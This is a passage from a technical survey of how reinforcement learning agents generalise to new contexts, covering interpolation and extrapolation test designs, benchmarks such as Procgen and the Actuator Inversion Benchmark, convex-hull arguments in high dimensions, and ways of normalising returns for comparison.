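Spaces A and B leave out some possible values. For mass, friction and gravity, B lies on only one side of A, with heavier blocks, higher friction and weaker gravity, whereas Packer and colleagues' extreme version extended both ways. An agent that does well on these B values may still fail with very light blocks. Each colour consists of a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. All three are below 0.5 in A and above 0.5 in B, so each space covers an eighth of all colours. The remaining three quarters, including pure red,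 belong to neither.

Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents across four tasks, three algorithms, three training schemes and five random seeds. Each of their test protocols varies only its listed variables and keeps all others at their defaults. In the pushing task, agents trained only on the default setting coped with new starting positions for the block but not with new goals. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these agents had already encountered many block positions by pushing the block all over the arena while exploring. The goal, by contrast, stayed fixed in every training episode. An agent can encounter a block position during training even when the researcher has held it out as a starting position, as one would expect from Witty and colleagues' distinction between reachable and unreachable states.

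Agents that trained with random goals handled new goals well. Those that trained with every variable drawn at random from A learned hardly anything, in some cases even after 100 million steps. These agents couldn't observe the variables' values. Ahmed and colleagues think the agents may have needed more training, or that there may be no single strategy that works for all the settings. A low score on B is no evidence about extrapolation for these agents, because they had not learned the task on A either.

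### Moderate and extreme ranges

Lee and colleagues divided their tests by distance from the training range. On the cart, they used these values:

| | Push force | Pole length |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 to 15, in steps of 1 | 0.40 to 0.60, in steps of 0.05 |
| Moderate test | 3, 3.5, 16.5, 17 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.70, 0.75 |
| Extreme test | 2, 2.5, 17.5, 18 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.80, 0.85 |

In both tests, including the "moderate" one, both factors are outside their training ranges. The design therefore tests two grades of full extrapolation, but not interpolation or the mixed regime. A push of 7.5 with a pole of 0.47 would have tested interpolation, since neither value is on the training list.

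A pole of 0.70, a moderate extrapolation here, lies inside the training range of the 2024 experiment.

The printed values for one environment, Ant, do not match their labels. Ant is a four-legged body in which a factor $m$ multiplies the mass of two legs and divides the mass of the other two. Training uses values of $m$ from 0.85 to 1.0, the moderate test uses 0.20 to 0.40, and the extreme test uses 0.40 to 0.60. The extreme values are closer to training than the moderate ones, so the two columns are probably swapped.

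### Validation contexts

Careful researchers reserve a separate set of contexts, called validation contexts, for choosing between settings of an algorithm or stages of its training. If they used the test contexts to choose, those contexts would no longer measure performance on something new.

Lee and colleagues used no validation set and picked the model with the highest return during training. This keeps the test contexts from influencing the choice, but it can favour a model that does well in the training contexts and poorly in others. Agarwal and colleagues chose their settings by the results on 54 unseen tasks in the wide grid and used them for all three grids, which may have given the wide grid an advantage. The 18 training tasks and 268 test tasks add up to all 286, so the 54 validation tasks must be among those that the paper counts as test tasks.

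Validation contexts can also play a much larger part in training. Usaratniwart and colleagues studied a developer who can fully observe one training environment but gets only a score from others, for instance because a client won't share data from its network. They trained simulated robots at the default physical settings. They then searched for a better reward function, retraining the policy after each change and keeping the changes that raised the average return in 25 validation environments. They ran the final test in 100 further environments. In both the validation and the test environments, they set two physical parameters to between 0.1 and 3 times their defaults.

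On Hopper, the average test return was 622 with ordinary training and 1,674 with the adjusted reward. Training directly on the default environment and the 25 validation environments gave 1,260, though this direct training did better than the adjusted reward on two of the four robots.

The regime of these tests depends on what counts as training. Usaratniwart and colleagues call everything up to 3 times the default "in-distribution", but the policy practised only at the default, so every other setting is extrapolation relative to that experience. Validation scores from the wider range also influenced the policy, though only as one number per candidate. Comparing this in-distribution score with that of an agent that had practised across the whole range would be misleading unless the difference is stated.

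### The training budget

The final decision is how many steps or episodes of training the agent gets, which limits how much it can practise in each context. In the 2024 cart experiment, 50,000 steps over 100 contexts left an average of 500 per context, the length of one perfect episode in the Gymnasium version. Lee and colleagues collected 200 training episodes for each of their model-based agents. Their cart has 11 training forces and 5 training lengths, so each of the 55 combinations came up between three and four times on average. An agent with so little practice may do badly in a new context simply because it has not finished learning.

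Training budgets are also hard to match between methods. The outer search by Usaratniwart and colleagues could run for 100 rounds with 60 candidates each, and each candidate trained for 81,920 steps. That comes to up to about 490 million steps, against 30 million for ordinary training. They argue that ordinary training had stopped improving by 30 million steps, which makes the comparison more reasonable. But they acknowledge that part of the gain may come from picking the best of many trained policies rather than from the adjusted reward.

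### Environments built from seeds

None of these test regions can be drawn in an environment that builds its levels from a random seed. Seeds 41 and 42 may produce completely different levels, and no level lies between two others. Kirk and colleagues found this kind of procedural content generation (PCG) in 21 of their 55 environments. They describe three protocols for it:

- Train on a single level and test on the full distribution. They found no purely seeded benchmark that does this, probably because it is so difficult.
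- Train on a small set of levels and test on the full distribution.
- Train on every level except a few random ones, and test on those. This shows little more than that the agent hasn't memorised its levels, but Kirk and colleagues would still make it the standard for all of reinforcement learning, in place of testing in the training environment.

Procgen, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), uses the protocol with a small training set. It has 16 games and two difficulty settings. The default is the hard setting, with 500 training levels and 200 million steps. The well-known figures of 200 levels and 25 million steps come from the easy setting, which is meant for researchers with less computing power.

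Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels after training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost all games, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Five hundred is close to the point where agents begin to generalise, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement. The total number of training steps was the same for every set, so an agent had 2 million steps per level with 100 levels but 2,000 with 100,000. In many games, scores on the training levels still rose as the set grew beyond a certain size. Cobbe and colleagues think the range of levels acts as a curriculum, so that what an agent learns on one level helps it on others.

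They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Most agents became competent at the first several levels. When the levels came in random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

If an agent fails on new Procgen levels, the cause could be the layout, the enemies or the background, and a researcher can't use the seed to change one while keeping the others fixed. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers could label the levels after generating them or inspect the generator to find its hidden parameters, but that setting those parameters to chosen values often takes even more work. In *CARL*, Benjamins and colleagues add that seeded games mostly measure how well an agent extracts useful features from images. The Procgen results give this some support, since larger networks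 did much better and a small, older design almost completely failed to train.

Seeds can produce more variety than a few adjustable numbers can. Cobbe and colleagues gave their generators as much freedom as possible so that memorising a narrow set of situations wouldn't be enough. Kirk and colleagues accept that some PCG is necessary for this variety, but recommend combining it with factors that the researcher controls. In Obstacle Tower, for example, an algorithm generates the floor plans while the researcher controls the visual appearance. In MiniHack, a researcher can specify a dungeon in detail and leave the rest to the generator. One could then train on many random layouts with two to four monsters. Testing on new layouts with three monsters would measure interpolation in the number of monsters, and testing on new layouts with eight would measure extrapolation.

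### Factors without an order

Some controllable factors are lists of labels, and the researcher can hold out either a single label or a combination of labels. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) describes CompoSuite, a set of simulated robot tasks with four such factors: the robot arm, the object, the obstacle and the objective. Each factor has four values, which gives 256 tasks.

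Holding out one arm removes 64 tasks and tests whether the agent can use an arm it has never controlled. Holding out one arm together with one object, such as the Jaco arm with the plate, removes 16 tasks. The agent still trains with that arm and with plates, but never together, so the test is combinatorial interpolation. Holding out a single task is an even easier test, because the agent has trained on every combination of three of that task's four elements. All three splits leave tasks unseen, so a score for "unseen tasks" doesn't show which split the researcher used.

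Generalisation to an unseen label is arguably not a well-defined problem, because nothing about a new label can be inferred from the known ones. CompoSuite provides an example. The agent receives 16 indicator inputs, one for each value of each factor, and exactly one in each group of four is switched on. If the researcher holds out a robot arm, its indicator is zero throughout training, so there is no data for adjusting the connections from that input. The indicator switches on for the first time in the test, and its effect on the network is arbitrary.

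Kirk and colleagues do treat a new label as a legitimate test, and they rank it as the hardest form of extrapolation. I think both positions are partly right, but their survey's is more useful in practice.

A researcher can always measure the return with a held-out arm, but whether there is any reason to expect success depends on what the agent observes. If the agent received the arm's lengths and masses instead of an indicator of which arm it was, the held-out arm would be described by ordered factors and might even lie between two training arms.

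### Robot bodies, skill sequences and language models

*AnyBody*, a 2025 benchmark for robot manipulation, applies similar categories to the robot's body. For interpolation, the agent trains on ten variations of an arm and then controls an unseen variation of the same arm. For composition, the test robot joins an arm and a gripper that both appeared in training, but never together. For extrapolation, the test robot is a different real-world arm. *AnyBody* also compares the robots and finds that the test robot is farther from the training robots in extrapolation than in composition.

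Composition here matches combinatorial interpolation. Interpolation is defined more loosely than in the cart example, because it requires only that the test arm belong to the same category as the training arms. An arm longer than any of the ten training arms could meet that condition, even though its length would make it a case of extrapolation.

*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) holds out sequences of skills. Its benchmark, RoboCombine, trains a robot policy on recordings of single skills, then tests whether it can carry out two of them in a given order. The test covers 19 pairs with 20 attempts each, and an attempt succeeds only if the robot completes both skills in order.

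This tests new combinations of familiar parts, but every test is also longer than anything in training. The second skill has to start with the robot and the objects wherever the first skill left them, and those positions may be unlike any starting position in the second skill's recordings. A low score could reflect trouble with combining skills, with longer tasks or with unfamiliar starting positions. Training on some pairs and testing on others would remove the difference in length.

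No benchmark in reinforcement learning for language models seems to have adopted the three regimes yet, though some have suitable factors. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 environments that generate problems and check the answers with code. Training on more environments consistently improved reasoning, much as training on more levels helps in Procgen. Problem type is an unordered factor and difficulty is an ordered one, so a researcher could hold out types, difficulties or combinations of the two.

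Difficulty in this system adapts to the model during training. A stronger model gets harder problems, so two models can finish with different training ranges. The same test problem could then be interpolation for one model and extrapolation for the other. To label the test, a researcher would first have to record the difficulties each model was trained on.

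## Does distance from the training range measure difficulty?

The regime labels record where a test context lies, but researchers usually read them as a guide to difficulty. They expect an agent to do well between its training contexts and worse outside them, because contexts with similar parameter values should call for similar behaviour. That expectation rests on several premises:

- Equal changes in different factors have roughly equal effects.
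- A small change in the context changes the dynamics and the reward only a little.
- If the dynamics and the reward change only a little, a policy that worked before still works.
- The training contexts surround the new contexts that count as interpolation.
- Contexts that need similar behaviour also look similar to the agent.

All of these premises hold in some environments and fail in others.

### Equal changes, unequal effects

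Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on Pendulum at the default settings, using the standard algorithm soft actor-critic, and gave it no information about the context. They then changed one factor at a time, multiplying its default value by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.2, and ran ten test episodes at each setting.

The agent did about equally well at every multiple of the limits on starting angle and starting velocity, but it failed at several settings of gravity, pendulum length, maximum speed and the simulator's time step. Scores fell gradually as the length moved away from its default in either direction. With the maximum speed, however, the agent did badly below 0.7 times the default and much better just above it. Setting a factor to 0.6 times its default can therefore barely affect performance or severely reduce it, depending on the factor. The contrast between Ball-in-Cup and Walker,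 whose test ranges were equally wide, also suggests that equal distances can differ in difficulty.

A low return in a new context isn't always a failure to generalise. Benjamins and colleagues note that changing a factor can lower the best achievable return, and can even make the task impossible. The threshold in maximum speed is probably a case of this. In the usual version of Pendulum, gravity is 10, length and mass are both 1, the motor's torque is at most 2, and the simulator caps the speed at 8 radians per second. Let $\varphi$ be the angle from the hanging position. Gravity slows a rising pendulum at a rate of $15 \sin\varphi$, and the motor can offset at most 6 of this. Between 0.41 and 2.73 radians, gravity is stronger than the motor, so the pendulum needs enough speed $\omega$ at the start of that stretch to coast through it:

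$$\tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 = \int_{0.41}^{2.73} (15\sin\varphi - 6)\, d\varphi \approx 13.6, \qquad \omega \approx 5.2$$

At 0.6 times the default, the cap is 4.8, so no policy can swing a hanging pendulum to the top. At 0.7 times the default, the cap is 5.6, which is enough. The sudden change comes from the physics of the task, and an agent trained at the lower cap would fail at it too.

All these tests count as extrapolation because the agent trained in a single context. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides such cases more finely. It uses "extrapolation" only for points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, which is the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains the training points. Points outside the affine hull count as "hyperpolation". An agent that has trained with lengths of 0.8 and 1.0 has some evidence of how length affects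 the task, and could extend the trend to 1.2. The affine hull of a single training context is that one point, so the Pendulum agent had no trend to extend for any factor.

### States within reach during training

The starting limits probably made no difference because they exposed the agent to almost no new states. In the usual version of Pendulum, training episodes already start at any angle, and the pendulum passes through a wide range of speeds as it swings. Changing the limits mostly changes how often episodes start in each of these familiar states.

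*Explore-Go*, by Weltevrede and colleagues, studies this difference directly. Like Witty and colleagues, they ask whether the agent could have reached the test states from its starting states in training. Their method begins training episodes with pure exploration, so that ordinary training starts from more varied states. This can bring some test states into the training data. They argue that it can also help with unreachable states, because an agent that learns from more varied states is less likely to rely on accidental features of a few of them.

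Exploration can let an agent with a short pole practise at angles and speeds that a longer pole would often produce, but it can't give the agent experience of new physics, because the context stays fixed within an episode.

Reachability also affects whether two contexts can require incompatible behaviour. Benjamins and colleagues show that for any two contexts, either a single policy is optimal in both, or there is a state the agent can reach in both where the best actions differ. Two game levels with no states in common therefore can't conflict, however different they are, while two carts with opposite controls share all their states and conflict almost everywhere.

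### Reversed controls

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* introduces the Actuator Inversion Benchmark to study such conflicts. An actuator is a motor or other part that turns the agent's action into a force. In an inverted context, the same action has the opposite effect. Formally, a factor $c$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$ multiplies the action before it reaches the environment:

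$$P^c(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s,\, c \cdot a)$$

The value halfway between the two is 0, where the action has no effect. An agent that has mastered both kinds of controls has learned nothing useful for that context. Blending the two learned behaviours doesn't help in the original contexts either. If one requires a push to the left and the other an equal push to the right, the average is no push, which is wrong in both.

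The benchmark uses the same two signs in training and testing, so it never tests a value between them. One of its other tasks, called ODE, does contain a gradual version of the reversal. The agent must keep a number $x$ near zero by choosing an action $a$, and $x$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = c_1 a + c_2 a^2$$

Both coefficients range from −5 to 5 in training. When $c_2$ is 0 and $x$ is positive, the agent needs a negative rate, so its action must have the opposite sign to $c_1$. The contexts $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_1 = -0.1$ therefore need opposite actions even though they are close together, while the distant contexts 0.1 and 5 need actions in the same direction. For an agent trained only at $c_1 = -3$ and $c_1 = 3$, a test at 0 would count as interpolation. But if $c_2$ is 2 in that test, any nonzero action increases $x$, so the agent's action should be zero, and it would have learned only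 to push one way at −3 and the other way at 3.

### Overlapping and non-overlapping contexts

The benchmark separates tasks by whether one policy can serve all contexts. Let $\bar{J}_c(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, rescaled with fixed lower and upper bounds for each task, and let $\pi^*_c$ be the best policy for that context. A set of contexts is non-overlapping if there is some $\epsilon > 0$ such that every policy that sees only the current state satisfies

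$$\max_{c} \left( \bar{J}_c(\pi^*_c) - \bar{J}_c(\pi) \right) \ge \epsilon$$

In other words, any policy that ignores the context falls short by at least $\epsilon$ somewhere. If there is no such $\epsilon$, the contexts overlap.

Under a strict reading, the definition would make many ordinary families of environments non-overlapping, since $\epsilon$ can be as small as 0.001 and two slightly different masses may need slightly different pushes. The paper treats the definition as conceptual and in practice labels tasks by whether their controls are incompatible and how well agents without the context perform. These agents therefore score poorly on non-overlapping tasks partly because the paper uses their performance to sort the tasks.

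The main comparison covers 14 tasks. The five overlapping tasks vary two physical quantities, such as gravity and motor strength. Eight of the others pair a physical quantity with reversed or swapped controls. In a swap, for example, the signal for a robot arm's shoulder goes to its wrist and vice versa. The paper calls the remaining task, ODE, weakly non-overlapping.

The table gives interquartile means over ten seeds for three of the agents. The first has neither the context nor a memory. The second receives the true context as an extra input. The third is the paper's method, DMA\*-SH, which infers the context from a window of recent steps and uses it to generate some of the policy network's weights.

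| Tasks | Agent | Training contexts | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | no context | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Overlapping | true context | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Overlapping | inferred context | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Non-overlapping | no context | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Non-overlapping | true context | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Non-overlapping | inferred context | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

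On non-overlapping tasks, the agent without context scores only 0.44 in the contexts it trained on, where the distance is zero. Its score falls by another 0.07 outside the training range, compared with 0.24 on overlapping tasks. The agent would therefore seem to generalise better on the tasks it never learned if we looked only at the drop from interpolation to extrapolation.

One would expect a limit of about one half when the controls may be reversed. Under reversed controls, a policy does exactly what its mirror image would do under normal ones. If a policy scores 1 under normal controls and its mirror image scores 0, the policy averages 0.5 across normal and reversed controls.

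In extrapolation, DMA\*-SH beats the agent without context by 58.1%, but the advantage is only 7.3% on overlapping tasks and 97.3% on non-overlapping ones. On the non-overlapping tasks it is already 90.9% in the training contexts, so most of the gain comes from working out how the controls behave, which an agent also has to do inside the training range.

The paper also proves that a standard kind of network with the context as an extra input can't exactly compute the product of state and context when both vary over intervals. Reversing the controls amounts to multiplying by the context, but the proof doesn't cover a sign that takes only two values. Such a network can switch exactly between two behaviours over any bounded range of states, and the agent with the true context did equally well on both groups of training contexts. A separate agent with memory but no access to the context scored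 0.78 on the non-overlapping contexts. Reversed controls seem to be hard mainly for agents that can't tell whether the controls are reversed.

The two agents that use the context do better in extrapolation on non-overlapping tasks than on overlapping ones. DMA\*-SH, for example, scores 0.73 on the non-overlapping tasks and 0.59 on the overlapping ones. But most of the non-overlapping tasks test the mixed regime, while the overlapping tasks test full extrapolation. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the scores don't show whether incompatible controls themselves make extrapolation easier.

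### When nearby contexts are safe

The ODE example shows that the best action can change completely between neighbouring contexts. That need not do much harm if choosing the wrong action costs little. Suppose that moving from a training context $c_0$ to a nearby context $c$ changes the expected return $J$ of every policy by at most $\delta$. Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy for $c_0$ and $\pi_c$ the best policy for $c$. Then

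$$J_c(\pi_0) \ge J_{c_0}(\pi_0) - \delta \ge J_{c_0}(\pi_c) - \delta \ge J_c(\pi_c) - 2\delta$$

The middle step holds because no policy beats $\pi_0$ in its own context. The old policy therefore loses at most $2\delta$ in the new context, whatever the best actions are.

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* uses a test environment called SimpleDirection, in which the state, action and context each have two coordinates. The next state is $s' = s + a + c$, and the reward is $s' \cdot c$. The best action in each coordinate is the sign of $c$, so it jumps from −1 to 1 as $c$ crosses zero. Near zero, the reward gives that coordinate almost no weight, so choosing the wrong sign lowers the reward only slightly. Similarly, with $c_1 = 0.1$ in the ODE task, a push in the wrong direction moves $x$ only slowly. Fully reversed controls are different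 because the context jumps straight from 1 to −1, skipping the values near zero where a wrong action has little effect.

The condition on $\delta$ is hard to satisfy because small differences in each step can add up over an episode. Near a threshold such as the pendulum's speed cap, a small change can also determine whether the task is possible.

The same paper makes the link between smoothness and distance more precise. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value $Q$ of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$:

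$$Q(s,a,c) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R^c + \gamma\, Q(s',a',c) \right]$$

Solving this for a new context requires that context's transitions and rewards. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces them with estimates from the training context. If chance plays no part in the environment, each action leads to a single next state. Let $s'_0$ be that state in the training context and $s'_c$ the corresponding state in the new one. Let $g$ be the rate at which the next state changes with the context, measured at $c_0$, and let $\Delta$ be the change in context. The estimate is

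$$s'_c \approx s'_0 + g\,\Delta$$

Suppose a pole has an angular velocity of 0.50 after a step at gravity 9.8, and each extra unit of gravity adds 0.01. The estimate for gravity 10.8 is then 0.51. A similar correction to the reward also accounts for the slightly different state the step leads to.

For a fixed policy, the error in the resulting values is at most

$$\|Q_{\text{estimated}} - Q_{\text{true}}\|_\infty \le K\,\|c - c_0\|^2$$

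where the constant $K$ grows with the curvature of the dynamics and rewards. Doubling the distance quadruples the bound. In a smooth environment, then, distance does limit the error, but only if one knows the derivatives and $K$ is moderate.

The proof also needs a small discount factor, $\gamma$. Its upper limit depends on how strongly the next state responds to its inputs and how quickly the policy's action changes with the state. If both rates are 1, $\gamma$ must be below 0.5. Practitioners often use 0.99, so the theorem explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it will in ordinary training.

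The experiments suggest that the idea is useful beyond the conditions of the proof. The paper reports the exact error for 100 slip probabilities in a small grid world where the agent may slip off a cliff. Near the training value, the error grew roughly with the square of the distance, as predicted. For larger problems, the method approximates what each recorded transition would have been in a nearby context. The paper compares agents trained on this artificial data with agents trained only in the original context and agents actually trained in nearby contexts.

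On SimpleDirection, the artificial data worked about as well as real training in nearby contexts, and much better than training in one context. The same ranking mostly held for a pendulum with varying physical parameters and a varying goal. In one case, where holding the goal position took a torque above 0.6, the artificial data worked better than the real data.

When a simulated cheetah had to run at a given speed, the benefit ended at higher speeds. For target speeds from 0 to 2, agents trained with artificial or real data from nearby contexts did almost as well as in the training context, while the agent trained in one context got worse. Above 2.6, the agent trained in one context did best. There is no obvious reason for an approximation around one point to help that far from it.

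All of this assumes that the agent can observe the context and that someone can supply the derivatives, usually from the simulator's equations. The agent then has information about how the environment changes with a factor that never varied during training. Benjamins and colleagues' Pendulum agent did not have this information.

### The convex hull in many dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that interpolation almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions, if it means that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training data. The idea that interpolation is the easy case also assumes that it happens.

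The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out. A square shrunk to 90% of its side length keeps 81% of its area, but a 100-dimensional cube shrunk in the same way keeps less than 0.003% of its volume. New points therefore tend to lie near the edge, where the training points rarely surround them.

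Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about $N$ training points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies inside their hull tends to 1 if $N$ is above the following threshold, and to 0 if it is below:

$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For $d = 100$, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that the required number also grows at least exponentially for other families of distributions.

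Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in three standard image datasets. They turned each image into 512 numbers, mostly with neural networks, and kept a random selection of them. When they kept 10, 81% to 95% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the images and the network. When they kept 30, only 0% to 22% did. Image classifiers perform well on such test images anyway, so the researchers conclude that a point's position relative to the hull is a poor indicator of generalisation.

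The argument is much weaker when only a few physical parameters vary. If a researcher draws 100 combinations of gravity and pole length uniformly from a rectangle, their convex hull leaves out about 12% of the rectangle on average. With 20 contexts, the number in the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, it leaves out about 37%. Many of that benchmark's interpolation tests with two continuous factors must therefore lie outside the hull of the sampled contexts. Yet the agents scored the same on these tests as in training, to two decimal places, so being just outside the hull apparently did not hurt their performance.

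The problem is milder still if one checks each factor's range separately, which is the other rule in the survey by Kirk and colleagues. For independently and uniformly drawn contexts, the chance that a new context lies within the sampled range of all $d$ factors is

$$\left( \frac{N-1}{N+1} \right)^d$$

With 100 training contexts, this is 96% for two factors and 82% for ten. It falls to 14% only with 100 factors.

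With camera images, by contrast, averaging an image of a pole of length 0.4 with one of a pole of length 0.6 gives a pole with a half-transparent tip, not a pole of length 0.5. A test at 0.5 can therefore be interpolation in pole length but extrapolation in pixels. Balestriero and colleagues showed in simulations that this can happen even when the data have only one underlying variable. If the data follow a curve that bends through many dimensions, the number of training points needed for interpolation still grows exponentially with the number of those dimensions.

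Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that we should look at the underlying variables. He trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and nearly all the test images lay inside the training hull in that compressed space.

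Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that compression can create the appearance of interpolation, which is a reason for caution about such results. They applied eight compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies inside the hull of the others, but many appear to in the resulting two-dimensional pictures. The preserved accuracy in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment is some evidence that his compressed space keeps the information needed for classification, but it doesn't show that the space preserves which points lie inside the hull.

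His other result doesn't depend on settling this. With 16 numbers, about half the test images were outside the hull, so he could compare the two explanations. Distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification much more reliably than being inside the hull. Images far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified even if they were inside the hull, and images just outside it were usually classified correctly. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all test images in its classification tasks lie outside the hull, but only to a limited extent.

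These findings support a link between distance and difficulty, at least for image classifiers, but the distance is between a trained network's representations of images. Two contexts can be close in gravity or pole length but far apart in such a representation, or the reverse.

### The same room in different coordinates

Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, show how much the choice of observations can matter. They trained two kinds of agent that learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action. The agents moved around one room of FourRooms, a grid world where they could turn left, turn right or step forward. After 100,000 steps, Mesbah and Wu stopped the training and tested the world models in three other rooms.

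The rules of movement were the same everywhere. Two of the test rooms lay outside the training range along one coordinate, as in the mixed regime, and the third lay outside it along both. Mesbah and Wu measured the error $E_c$ in predicting a single step and compared it with the average error in the training room:

$$G_c = \log_{10}\left( \frac{E_c}{\bar{E}_{\text{train}}} \right)$$

A value of 1 means ten times the training error. The experiment used three kinds of observation. The first gave the agent's direction and its position on the whole map. The second gave the agent's direction and its distances to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, left and right. The third combined the two.

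When the agents observed map positions, the error increased in the new rooms, especially further outside the training range. It stayed much more stable when they observed distances to obstacles, and combining the two gave results in between. Both kinds of agent showed this pattern.

The new rooms also had different layouts, so Mesbah and Wu ran separate tests in which they moved the training room across the map without changing anything inside it. In one test they moved it by 26 cells, twice its width. This is extrapolation for an agent that observes its map position, because every input in the moved room is outside the training range. An agent that observes distances to obstacles receives the same inputs as in the training room. Mesbah and Wu describe the distance observations as an optimistic case because they suit this change so well.

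They also changed the layout without moving the room. The map positions then stayed within the training range, but errors near the moved obstacles were to be expected, because those observations don't show where the obstacles are and interpolating between familiar positions can't supply that information.

These results concern prediction, and a larger prediction error does not necessarily lower the agent's return. But the cart experiment by Prasanna and colleagues measured performance, and there too the effect of an unfamiliar pole length depended on the observations.

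Learning a representation doesn't reliably remove the problem. TD-MPC, one of the two agents in FourRooms, makes its predictions in an internal representation that it learns. Mesbah and Wu trained a simple classifier to read the agent's direction from this representation in the training room, then applied it in other rooms. The classifier didn't always work there, and its largest failures came when the agent had learned from map positions and the room had moved.

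## Why scores from different regimes and papers are hard to compare

Besides how well the agent extrapolates, an extrapolation score depends on the agent's observations (as seen in FourRooms), the difficulty of the test contexts, the amount of training and the formula that turns returns into scores. Two papers can use the same regime labels but differ in all four of these factors.

### Test contexts with a lower maximum

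Suppose an agent averages 480 in its training contexts, where the best achievable return is 500, and 380 in the test contexts. If the best achievable return in the test contexts is 400, the agent falls 20 points short in both sets of contexts. If it is 500, the agent's shortfall grows from 20 points to 120. The return drops by 100 in either case, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether the agent failed to generalise. Easier test contexts can cause the opposite error, making an agent seem to generalise better than it does, as on MountainCar, where the extreme settings were mostly easy.

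Benjamins and colleagues therefore propose measuring how far a policy falls short of the best return in each context. They call the average shortfall the optimality gap:

$$\text{OG}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\, G_{c,\pi^*} - G_{c,\pi} \,\right]$$

$G_{c,\pi}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, $G_{c,\pi^*}$ is the best achievable return in that context, and $p(c)$ is the distribution over contexts of interest. In the example, the optimality gap is 20 in training and either 20 or 120 in testing.

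Researchers rarely know the best achievable return, so Benjamins and colleagues suggest substituting the return of a separate agent trained on each context. They tried this on the cart and on Pendulum, with 64 lengths drawn from a range for each task. For each task, they trained one general agent on all 64 contexts in turn, without giving it the length as an input, and 64 specialists on one context each. Every agent then played ten episodes in each context it had trained on.

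On the cart, the general agent's mean, median and interquartile mean scores were all at least 30 points lower than the specialists'. On Pendulum it also scored lower, but by less. Thirty points is modest when the maximum is 500, yet the general agent completed around 40% fewer episodes on the cart. The two results are compatible because an episode in which the pole falls at step 460 counts as a failure but scores only 40 points below the maximum.

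None of these contexts was new to the agents, so the experiment measures how much performance an agent loses by handling 64 contexts with one policy, before any generalisation is needed. Someone who tested the general agent on new lengths and compared it with specialists would see the same loss and could mistake it for a failure to generalise.

The substitute makes the optimality gap look too small if a specialist doesn't find the best policy for its context. The estimated gap can even be negative, because a general agent can beat the specialists if variety helps it learn, as it seemed to in some Procgen games. Benjamins and colleagues add that the estimate depends on how many contexts have a specialist.

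Even an exact optimality gap can be hard to interpret, because it compares the agent with the best policy for each context, and a single policy may not be able to match them all. For example, an agent that can't tell whether its controls are reversed will have a large gap however well it has learned.

### Scaling between a random and an expert agent

The optimality gap is measured in points of return, so a shortfall of 30 counts the same whether the maximum is 500 or 50. Prasanna and colleagues avoid this by placing each return on a scale between a random policy and an expert:

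$$\text{score} = \frac{G_{\text{agent}} - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{expert}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

For each of a selection of contexts, they trained expert agents with five random seeds and set the top of the scale at the highest average return over 50 episodes. They set the bottom at the best of five random policies. This scaling corrects for contexts that are hard for every agent. On Walker, the score of the cRSSM, their agent that feeds the context into its learned model, falls from 0.982 in interpolation to 0.677 in extrapolation. Because of the scaling, a lower achievable return is unlikely to be the main reason for this drop.

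This holds only if the experts are a good standard for comparison, and the best of five runs is a high standard. Suppose an algorithm averages 800 in a context, with a standard deviation of 50 between runs, and a random policy scores 0. The best of five runs will average about 858. A typical run of the same algorithm, trained in that context, would then have a normalised score of 0.93.

The experts also received numerical observations, even when Prasanna and colleagues used these experts to score agents that saw only images. They chose this to get an optimistic upper limit. An agent with images can therefore lose points because it can't see something the expert could, rather than because the physics is unfamiliar.

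There were also more test contexts than experts, so agents in a context without its own expert were scored against the nearest expert. Suppose that a random policy earns 0 and that experts exist only for motor strengths of 0.1 and 0.5, with returns of 200 and 900. At 0.25, where the best achievable return is 600, an agent that earns 300 is compared with the expert at 0.1 and scores 1.5. At 0.35, where the best is 750, a perfect agent is compared with the expert at 0.5 and scores only 0.83. The error is largest where the achievable return changes quickly, which for many tasks is likely to be at the extreme settings where researchers test extrapolation. Training more experts reduces the error but takes several training runs for each additional context.

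The formula also gives unstable scores where experts hardly beat random policies. If the expert earns 60 and the random policy 50, a 5-point fluctuation moves the score by half the scale. Papers that use such scores should report the expert and random returns alongside them, so that readers can spot these contexts.

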